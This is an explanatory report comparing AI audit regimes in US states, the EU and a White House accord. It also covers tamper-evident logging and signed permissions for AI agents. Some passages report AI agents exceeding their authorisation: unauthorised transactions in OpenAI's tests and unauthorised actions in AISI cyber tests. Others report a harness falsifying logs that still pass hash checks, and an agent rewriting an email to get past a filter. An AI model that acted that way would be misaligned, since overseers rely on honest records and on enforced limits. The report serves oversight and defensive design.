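Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so a failed audit cannot automatically stop a release in either state. California's SB 813 explicitly settles whether a failed audit by one of its approved auditors can do so.

Illinois comes closer to licensing developers. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it keeps a current disclosure statement on file and pays its fees. However, the statement covers the company's identity, locations, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a developer that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the rule's $500 million revenue threshold.

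A bad audit has no similar effect. National Law Review lists fines for conduct such as failing to obtain an audit, concealing an incident or breaking the company's own framework, but no penalty that blocks a model. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, likened it to federal securities law, under which companies disclose information and investors judge it. In the firm's reading, the bill did not empower Illinois to decide which models are good or bad. Under the audit clause described earlier, the auditor also has no certificate to withhold. It therefore appears that a failed audit can lead to a fine but cannot by itself stop a release. Whether a court would halt one on other grounds is untested.

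An annual audit would also come too late for many releases. If a developer released a model in February, received the auditor's report in December and published the findings in January, customers would have used the model for 11 months before the public learned of a problem. The developer might already have replaced the model. An unfavourable report could still help the Attorney General win a penalty, or persuade the board to delay the next model.

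### The European Union: certificates for products, supervision for models

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has two main groups of high-risk AI systems. One group, listed in Annex III, covers sensitive uses such as biometrics, hiring, education, policing and border control. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for all of these uses except biometrics. A provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark found on many European products. A provider of a biometric system can also assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist, it must involve a notified body in the assessment.

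The other group is AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. Their assessors will also have to consider the AI Act's requirements. Rost's observation that only biometric identification requires a notified body therefore applies to the Annex III list, but not to these products. The same is true of the GW Regulatory Studies Center's general description of the EU regime as relying on the manufacturer's own declaration.

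A notified body has much greater powers than an American auditor can count on. Under Annex VII, it examines the provider's technical documentation, has full access to the training and testing data, and can run its own tests. If that is not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. A provider that needs a certificate cannot lawfully put its system on the market if the body refuses one.

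Under Article 44, certificates last up to four years for systems on the Annex III list and up to five for AI in regulated products, and renewal requires a new assessment. While a certificate is valid, the notified body carries out periodic audits. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment even if the certificate is still valid.

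The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act will affect frontier developers mainly through its chapter on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. But the developer doesn't need a certificate, and no notified body examines the model before release.

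The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The $600 million fine in the earlier example is 200 times Illinois's maximum for a repeated violation.

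The Commission's power to restrict a model is the closest any of these rules comes to stopping a frontier release on safety grounds. A developer that needs a certificate must wait for the assessor's approval, but a developer of a general-purpose model can release it unless the Commission intervenes. Without annual inspections, the Commission may not notice a problem in time, though it can open an evaluation when its panel of scientific experts raises an alarm.

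A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with these duties. Developers that don't follow the Code are still bound by the duties and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. For models with systemic risk, signatories write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They must also arrange independent outside evaluations, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code resembles the frameworks that companies already wrote for themselves, but the Commission, which includes the AI Office, can fine developers.

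### Outside scrutiny without legal force

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord fits on one page, and the president called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

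The companies promised four layers of oversight. First, they would monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and attempts to enter technical systems without permission. Second, an internal team would check that these controls worked and fix any faults. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would test the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure the company dealt with any problems reported.

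As written, the accord left most of the important decisions to each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but in the meantime two auditors could use quite different tests and both report that a company's controls work.

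CNA (2026) reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They would also announce a process for putting the controls in place by that day. They would have minimum internal standards ready by 31 January 2027 and "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then.

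These milestones make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. They are less useful for learning what the auditor found, because the accord guarantees a report only to the board committee. The accord also creates no legal penalty for a company that misses a date or disregards a finding.

Some developers have also promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who works on site could notice changes that an annual visitor would miss. But under a pledge, the company decides who enters, what they see and when they leave. California's executive order asked experts to consider requiring developers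 to admit state-approved verifiers. Under such a requirement, evaluators' access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

Commercial certification is another voluntary form of scrutiny. Several developers are already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that could gain a small legal role in California. Under SB 813, the state must accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. According to Mondaq, this could include work done under ISO/IEC 42001, after a comparison to identify any gaps.

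AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance. It adds an incentive that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find them beforehand. Like ISO/IEC 42001, however, it is a commercial arrangement. A company that fails certification may lose access to affordable insurance, but no authority will fine it for failing.

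### What different audits can detect

An "audit" can mean a few weeks of questions to a chatbot or several years of access to a company's staff, computers and records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and others, sets out four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish kinds of audit. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but the paper specifies what each level would miss.

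At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on a particular system. The auditor can query several versions of it, switch off some of its safety filters and read a limited set of internal documents. This can reveal an obvious flaw in a safeguard or a dangerous capability that shows up in standard tests. But the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. A level 1 audit can't detect deliberate concealment, undisclosed training runs, or differences between what the documents describe and what employees do.

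A level 2 audit takes at least several months and covers the company more broadly. The auditor samples training and testing logs, inspects records of computing use, interviews employees and repeats some of the company's tests. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one customers receive. Such an audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but it can still miss sophisticated fraud and problems outside the samples.

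At Level 3, auditors have full access to the models over several years and can examine any system or decision, while automated monitoring alerts them to changes. This should let them detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. A company could still deceive them by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, test computer chips for tampering and check tamper-evident records across the company's systems. The paper suggests that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even then, a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a trusted cryptographic algorithm could defeat the auditors.

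In January 2026, the paper described level 1 as achievable immediately and predicted that level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible, and put the annual cost of either at several million dollars. It recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

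Even with more access to a model, an auditor can miss risks by examining the wrong thing. A company may show the auditor its best-controlled public model while employees use a riskier one internally. It may also change a model's tools or filters a week after the audit, making the conclusions out of date. Components that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system, as when a harmless chatbot gains the ability to run a long chain of programs. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company and keep monitoring it for changes.

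An Illinois auditor has to judge whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework. A level 1 audit could not establish this reliably, because it cannot detect when a developer's practice differs from its documents. The auditor would need something closer to level 2.

The dates attached to the White House accord raise a similar problem. A company that hired its auditor on 31 December 2026 would have 31 days before the target date for its board review. A level 2 audit takes months, so the committee would have to rely on a quicker check unless the auditor had started earlier.

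The paper's level 3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. California's SB 813 lets the assessed company pay its verifier, and in Illinois the developer hires its own auditor. Giving auditors more access would therefore not be enough for either state to reach level 3.

The table compares the main rules. Its last column covers the consequences that follow for the developer or provider.

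| Rule | Who assesses, against what | Access | How often | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | The developer, against its own framework | No routine outside access | No outside schedule | The public sees the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | A state-approved or registered auditor, against state requirements | Agreed with the developer | When the developer chooses | The developer | No automatic penalty; possible effect in a lawsuit |
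| **New York RAISE Act** | The developer, under a template like California's | No routine outside access | No yearly audit | The public and the state, through disclosures | Legal penalties, but no audit to fail |
| **Illinois SB 315** | An independent auditor, against the Act and the developer's framework | Enough to judge compliance and internal controls | Yearly from 2028 | The state and the public, with redactions | Fines for violations, up to $1 million and then $3 million; no automatic block on release |
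| **EU: most Annex III systems** | The provider, against the AI Act | The provider's own records | Before sale and after substantial changes | Authorities can ask for the records | Fines or removal from the market |
| **EU: systems that need a notified body** | The notified body, against the AI Act | Documents, data and tests; the model itself if necessary | Before sale, then periodically | The provider and the authorities | No certificate, or its suspension or withdrawal |
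| **EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk** | The developer, then the Commission if it investigates, against the AI Act | Documents, programming interface, source code | When the Commission decides | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
| **White House accord** | An auditor the company hires, against the company's controls | Agreed with the company | First milestones in December 2026 and January 2027 | The board committee | No legal penalty |
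| **ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1** | An outside auditor, against the standard | Agreed for the certification | Repeat checks to keep the certificate | The company; customers see the certificate | Loss of the certificate, and perhaps of business |

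## Audit logs: what they must record and who can test them

An auditor who samples a developer's logs can learn only what somebody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emails an attachment to a press address. Its own log records a click of approval in its chat window, and the mail server's log confirms the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of permitting the email. Whether the firm kept its promise depends on which record counts as approval and who wrote it.

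### What a useful log contains

For each action, a log should record who instructed the agent, which version of the model ran, which tool it called and with what inputs, who approved the action, and when. Leaving out the inputs can make an entry almost worthless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records that a database query was made, but not what was asked or returned. An auditor could count such queries but couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up one customer or a million.

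A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires approval before an agent spends money, but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent obeyed, however many entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues call such a case "undecidable" rather than a pass or a fail. Logs also need to record the order of events. Suppose a filter blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was trying to get round the filter.

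Approvals are easy to record badly. A click in the agent's own chat window shows only that the software registered a click under somebody's account. In Zhao's example, the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission that names the recipient and identifies the attachment. One permission can cover a batch of documents, so people don't face so many separate approvals that they stop reading the emails. The privacy association IAPP makes a similar point about human oversight in general. A named reviewer with defined authority and a record of what happened would be evidence that someone supervised a system, but an organisational chart doesn't prove it.

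*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss human failures of delegation and oversight, such as confusion over who does what. Ojewale (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, would therefore record the company's decisions, including approvals and waivers, alongside the technical events. If a manager waived a safety test before a release, an auditor could then see who did it and when.

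Even a well-designed log can be inadequate for an audit in four ways. It may leave events out (a failure of completeness), or someone may change it afterwards (integrity). The company may delete it too soon (retention) or refuse to show it to an outsider (access).

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Cryptography helps most with integrity. A hash function turns a record of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash, and even a small change to the record produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the previous one as well as on the new entry:

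h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose an agent copies 120 files, then 450, then 305, and the chain starts from 0. The first hash is 120. The second is 7 × 120 + 450 = 1,290, which shortens to 290. The third is 7 × 290 + 305 = 2,335, which shortens to 335. Later, an employee changes the second entry from 450 to 50.

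| Entry | Files copied | Original hash | Files after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 450 | 290 | 50 | 890 |
| 3 | 305 | 335 | 305 | 535 |

The change alters the second hash and every hash after it, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find that it doesn't match the stored hashes. The toy function would not stop a careful forger, who could also change the third entry to 105 and bring the last hash back to 335. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second change that restores the last hash.

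However, a company that holds the whole chain can replace the stored hashes too. Its log would then have the hashes 120, 890 and 535, which are consistent. An outsider who has a copy of the last hash can detect this. If an auditor received 335 on the day, a chain that ends in 535 reveals the change, even if the auditor had never seen the log before. The company could still rewrite any entries made since it last shared a hash, which is up to a day's entries if it shares one daily.

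The outsider's copy can't reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose the agent also copied 800 files between the second and third entries, and the software didn't log it. The chain would still be 120, 290 and 335, and it would still match the auditor's number.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a working coding agent to show that a falsified log can still pass a hash-chain check. The software that connects an AI model to its tools, called a harness, usually writes the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's log and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

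Logs can also omit events when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool requests, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified and found tool requests missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across the harnesses studied, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and SWE-agent produced nearly all of them. A reader could not have identified those 33 from the records alone.

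The same researchers examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Thirteen had no such record at all, and the other three had only a log that the framework wrote. The researchers used an AI model to assess the source code, so the results warrant some caution, though a check with a second company's model also found no framework that fully qualified.

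### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To confirm one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the company hashes each entry, combines the first two hashes, combines the last two, and then combines the two results into a single number called the root. An outsider keeps a copy of the root.

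To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company shows the auditor entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the outsider's copy. The contents of the other three entries stay secret. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a related design by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up 3 kilobytes.

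Certificate Transparency uses this method to protect the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement that the site belongs to the bank. An issuer that makes a mistake or is hacked may give a criminal a certificate for the bank's address. Issuers therefore submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. A log's operator can prove that the log contains a particular certificate and that today's log only adds to yesterday's. The bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

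The system needs witnesses as well as mathematics, because a dishonest operator could show the bank one version of the log and everyone else another. People who compared the roots they received would notice the difference. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs an append-only log of its own agents on its own systems.

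Certificate Transparency also has a safeguard against missing entries that logs of AI agents' actions lack. Major browsers reject most certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a criminal. An agent's email, however, arrives whether or not anyone logged it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system that anchors its records on a blockchain, expressly excludes completeness from its goals. A developer could imitate the browsers by sending every external action through a gateway that blocks anything without a log receipt, but this would work only if the agent could not bypass the gateway.

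### Testing whether anything is missing

An auditor can test whether recorded events happened by picking entries from a log and looking for supporting evidence. To find events missing from the log, the auditor has to start from an independent source and look for each item in the log. Financial auditors do this when they trace confirmations from a company's customers or suppliers into its accounts.

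In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's log is signed, passes every cryptographic check, and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The comparison doesn't explain the gap, because a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. For an AI developer, independent sources could include network records, cloud-computing bills, or the logs of websites the agent visited.

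A modest sample is enough to catch careless logging. If 1% of sessions are missing from the log, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen sessions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, because the chance that all 300 were logged is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If the auditor finds no gaps, that is good reason to think that less than 1% of sessions are missing, though it doesn't prove that the log is complete.

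Auditors need much larger samples to find rarer gaps. If 0.1% of sessions are missing, checking 300 gives a 26% chance of finding a gap, and the auditor would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If a company hid one session in a million, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03% chance of including one. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment would do better to concentrate on risky sessions, such as those that connected to outside computers, or to have software compare every item.

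Dai and colleagues tested a full comparison by keeping a second record outside the harness and using software to compare the two records in both directions. The second record covered the harness's messages to and from the model and the programs the harness ran. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about fabricated text. In an earlier test, the software caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the researchers had specified beforehand.

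Readers did much worse without a second record. On a different set of runs, one AI model detected 49% of the alterations, and another detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37%. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and covered only five harnesses, so the exact rates may not hold for agents that work for days.

The experiment assumed that whoever ran the second record was honest. To check this, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 messages, and all of them matched. A frontier developer that tests its own model in its own data centre would be the provider, the operator and the author of the log, so a match between its records would show only that the company was consistent. The second record would have to come from someone else, such as a cloud host, a network operator or an assessor with equipment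 on site.

Zhao proves a general version of this limit. If an agent takes a forbidden action and the company leaves it out of the log, the log can be identical to one from an agent that took only permitted actions. No method of reading the log can tell the two cases apart, so a log that the company keeps alone can never establish that every action was permitted. It can still reveal a breach, because one recorded violation is enough.

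### What promises, laws and standards require

The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 don't mention audit logs. The monitoring that companies promised in the 2026 White House accord would normally produce records, but a promise to monitor doesn't commit a company to any of the four qualities. A company could keep the promise and still delete its log after a week without showing it to anyone.

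Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant. The article does not require tamper-evident logs or a second record from an independent source.

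Article 19 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use a system. The six-month minimum is too short for a yearly audit, because an auditor who arrived at the end of December might find that the company had lawfully deleted everything from before July.

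Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these begin in December 2027 at the earliest. They would not normally cover a coding agent that a frontier developer uses internally.

In a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC (2025) lists typical parts of a log entry, including a timestamp, the source, the type of event and its content. Under the draft, organisations choose which events to log according to risk and explain their criteria in the technical documentation. ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers often discover what they should have logged only after a system is running. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets the organisation decide what to leave out of the log. An assessor could at least compare the log with the organisation's own list of relevant events.

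According to Zhao, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage by late August 2026. The draft recommends timestamps but does not strictly require them, and it has a section on third-party access. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, will accompany the international one. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard connects the technical work to the AI Act, so companies that follow it can be presumed to comply with the Act.

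Existing certificates do not necessarily show that a company's logs are complete. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures for managing AI. Similarly, a SOC 2 report, written by accountants, covers a service company's controls. For the more demanding type of SOC 2 report, the auditor tests whether the controls operated over a period of months. Under any such scheme, including AIUC-1, a company can follow its logging procedure in every sampled case and still have gaps in its log, which may go unnoticed unless the assessor also compares the log with an outside source.

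The strictest proposal comes from *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the highest of its four assurance levels, companies would keep tamper-evident logs across their whole infrastructure, using open-source tools that experts had mathematically proved to work as specified. According to the paper, this might be possible in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. Developers can already protect individual logs with hash chains and outside deposits, but covering every system in a large company is harder.

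### What logging costs

Speed and storage don't seem to be serious obstacles. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. In Dai and colleagues' test, the second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, though it could have been stored in only slightly more space than the logs. Both experiments were small, and a developer with millions of users would pay more.

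Privacy is a harder problem. A detailed log of an AI agent may contain customers' emails, medical questions and passwords, and anyone who stole it would get all of them at once. Data-protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it, while an auditor would like them to keep it. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site, describes the AI Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep logs.

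Companies can reduce this conflict by putting only the hash of each message in the chain and storing the message elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the message and the chain still passes its checks. The company should add random data to each message before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and test the guess against the hash. Zhao also recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed to check the claim. For example, a mail gateway could record a recipient and the hash of an attachment without keeping the attachment.

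Trade secrets are a reason to control how auditors see a log, but a weak reason to refuse access. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers sometimes do when one company considers buying another. The paper also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company withholds a record without good reason.

A company may also pay for logs that nobody reads. Unread logs can still help investigators after an accident, but they won't prevent one. Reviewing a million sessions at one minute each would take more than 16,000 hours, which is one eight-hour day of work for about 2,000 people. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and someone must have the time and authority to act on what it flags.

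### What a developer can show without an assessor

Integrity is the property of a log that a developer grading itself can come closest to proving. The developer could publish the log's last hash every day, which would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the contents. Anyone who later saw the log could check that the developer had not rewritten it, and anyone could see if the developer skipped a day. Outsiders would still have to keep copies of the published hashes, but they wouldn't need expertise or special access.

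The same hashes help outsiders check whether a developer has retained its logs. If a developer publishes a hash in January and produces the matching log in December, it has kept that log. An outsider should choose which month's log to request, because the developer could otherwise pick the only month it had kept.

A developer can easily demonstrate access by opening its logs to researchers during a quiet year, but it can just as easily close them after an accident, when they matter most.

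A developer cannot show on its own that its audit log is complete, whatever it publishes. Someone else has to hold a second record, and an assessor has to be free to compare it with the log. A certification scheme that tested only the developer's own files could miss omitted entries, just as a voluntary framework could. To prevent this, the rules would have to name an independent source of records for each important kind of action and let the assessor obtain those records directly from the cloud host or network operator.

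## Limits on what an AI agent is permitted to do

A permission check can stop an agent's mistake before it happens, as long as something other than the agent does the checking, whereas a log can only expose the mistake afterward.

Suppose Ana wants an AI agent to read her calendar for the dates of a conference and pay the Harbour Hotel up to $200 for a room within the next 24 hours. If she types this into a chat window, only the model's interpretation of her sentence limits the agent to $200. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed digital permission that outside services can check independently.

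### One permission and four attempts to use it

Ana's permission might contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Granted by | Ana |
| Usable by | Her travel agent, under its own identity number |
| Calendar | Read only |
| Payment | Harbour Hotel, one payment of up to $200 |
| Valid | 9 a.m. Monday to 9 a.m. Tuesday |
| Passing on | Not allowed |
| Cancellation | Address where services can check whether Ana has cancelled |
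| Signature | Ana's |

The permission forbids anything it doesn't mention, so Ana doesn't have to rule out every other hotel. Her signature prevents the agent from quietly changing $200 to $2,000.

The next table shows four attempts to use the permission. Each starts with the $200 unspent.

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The travel agent pays the Harbour Hotel $180 at 3 p.m. on Monday | Allowed | Every field matches |
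| It pays the Harbour View Hotel $180 at 3 p.m. on Monday | Refused | Wrong payee |
| It pays the Harbour Hotel $180 at 10 a.m. on Tuesday | Refused | The permission expired an hour earlier |
| It hands the permission to a second agent, which tries to pay the Harbour Hotel $180 on Monday | Refused | The permission names another agent and forbids passing on |

The payment service compares each request with the permission and rejects a payment to the wrong hotel, whatever the reason for the request. The agent may have misread a name, or a malicious web page may have given it false instructions (a "prompt injection").

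The spending limit needs more care than the other fields. If Ana had allowed several payments totalling up to $200, the agent could send two $150 requests at the same moment. A service that checked both before recording either would approve $300 in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the money before it approves a payment. The first request would reserve $150, and the second would fail because only $50 remained.

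### Passing a permission on and taking it back

Sometimes a user wants one agent to enlist another. Suppose Ana does allow her travel agent to pass the permission on, and it gives a payment agent a limit of $150 and a deadline of 6 p.m. on Monday. The payment service then enforces the stricter value of each field. For a chain of n permissions with spending limits L₁ to Lₙ, the effective limit is

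L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

If the travel agent had written $500 instead of $150, the limit would still be Ana's $200. Engineers call this narrowing of permissions "attenuation". According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can ensure that no agent in the chain expands the permission it received.

The second agent also has to interpret the limits correctly. South and colleagues give the example of a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of its permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves this version before work begins.

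Even narrow permissions can be harmful in combination. If Ana's agent is allowed to read her calendar and fill in the hotel's booking form, it could copy a medical appointment into the box for special requests without exceeding either permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session in order to reject prohibited combinations of actions, though somebody still has to decide which combinations to prohibit.

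If the conference is called off at noon on Monday, Ana can revoke the permission at the address it contains. A payment service that checks this address before every payment will refuse the agent's payments from then on. One that checks every ten minutes may let a payment through until 12:10. But constant checking is a risk to privacy. South and colleagues warn that the companies running such identity services, for example Google or Facebook, could track an agent's dealings across many websites.

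Revoking permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Ana would need a refund for a payment made at 11:50, and the agent's provider may still hold a copy of her calendar.

A cancellation should also reach any agents further down the chain. VERA, another system in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, treats permissions as a network of links. When a user removes a link, an agent that relied on it loses access unless an independent route still authorises it. The payment agent would lose Ana's permission but could keep any permission it had from her employer.

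### The consent a user cannot give

An AI agent needs consent from the user who assigns the task and from the owner of each system it uses. For example, a user who wants a hotel room can let an agent spend her money and read her calendar, but only the hotel can let it use the staff booking system. If she told the agent to get her a room "whatever it takes", she would widen her own consent but not the hotel's.

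Owners give or refuse this consent through accounts, passwords and access rules. Many websites also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. South and colleagues note that the file is only a guide, and suggest that websites use it to direct agents to a separate entry point where they can present their permissions. Visa already has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, according to *Provable Authority*. Knowing whose agent it is helps an owner decide whether to admit it, but the owner can still refuse.

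The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act also make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Legislators wrote both laws with human intruders in mind, though, and blame is harder to assign when an agent gains access in a way that neither its user nor its developer intended.

Experts can also leave the limits of an agent's permission unclear. In cyber tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) authorised agents to attack a simulated network and gave them live internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI did not specify how the agents could use that access, and later identified this as a possible cause of unauthorised actions outside the network.

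A mistake about the user's consent raises a different legal problem. Under the doctrine of "apparent authority", which South and colleagues discuss, a person can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would have thought the person had authorised it. Ana might therefore have to pay for a booking she never approved. Courts have not settled how this doctrine applies to AI agents, but if the hotel could have checked the agent's permission, it would be harder for the hotel to claim that it was misled.

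### Technical standards for permissions

Much of the technology already exists. When someone clicks "allow" to let an app see their calendar, the service often uses a standard called OAuth, which gives the app a digital token so the user doesn't have to reveal a password. The token has a "scope", such as permission to read events but not change them. An ordinary scope usually covers a broad category of access, so it suits the calendar part of Ana's permission better than the payment part.

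Companies have built newer protocols for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed "mandate", according to *Provable Authority*. The mandate includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so it no longer matches if someone changes the price or payee. Researchers have proposed making each mandate valid only once to stop a thief from reusing a copy. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a separate protocol that agents use at checkout.

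The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November. NIST has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). A concept paper sets no requirements that a certifier could test against, so an assessor who wanted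 to certify agent permissions today would have to use another standard or write the criteria.

### Developers' rules and binding law

Developers publish their own rules for how agents should behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, says the company trains its models on principles called the Model Spec. OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy for when they must stop and get the user's approval, for example before certain purchases.

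OpenAI measured the policy's effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Better training and the written policy both helped, but neither blocks unauthorised transactions the way a payment service would if it only allowed payments to the Harbour Hotel. OpenAI can also change the policy at any time.

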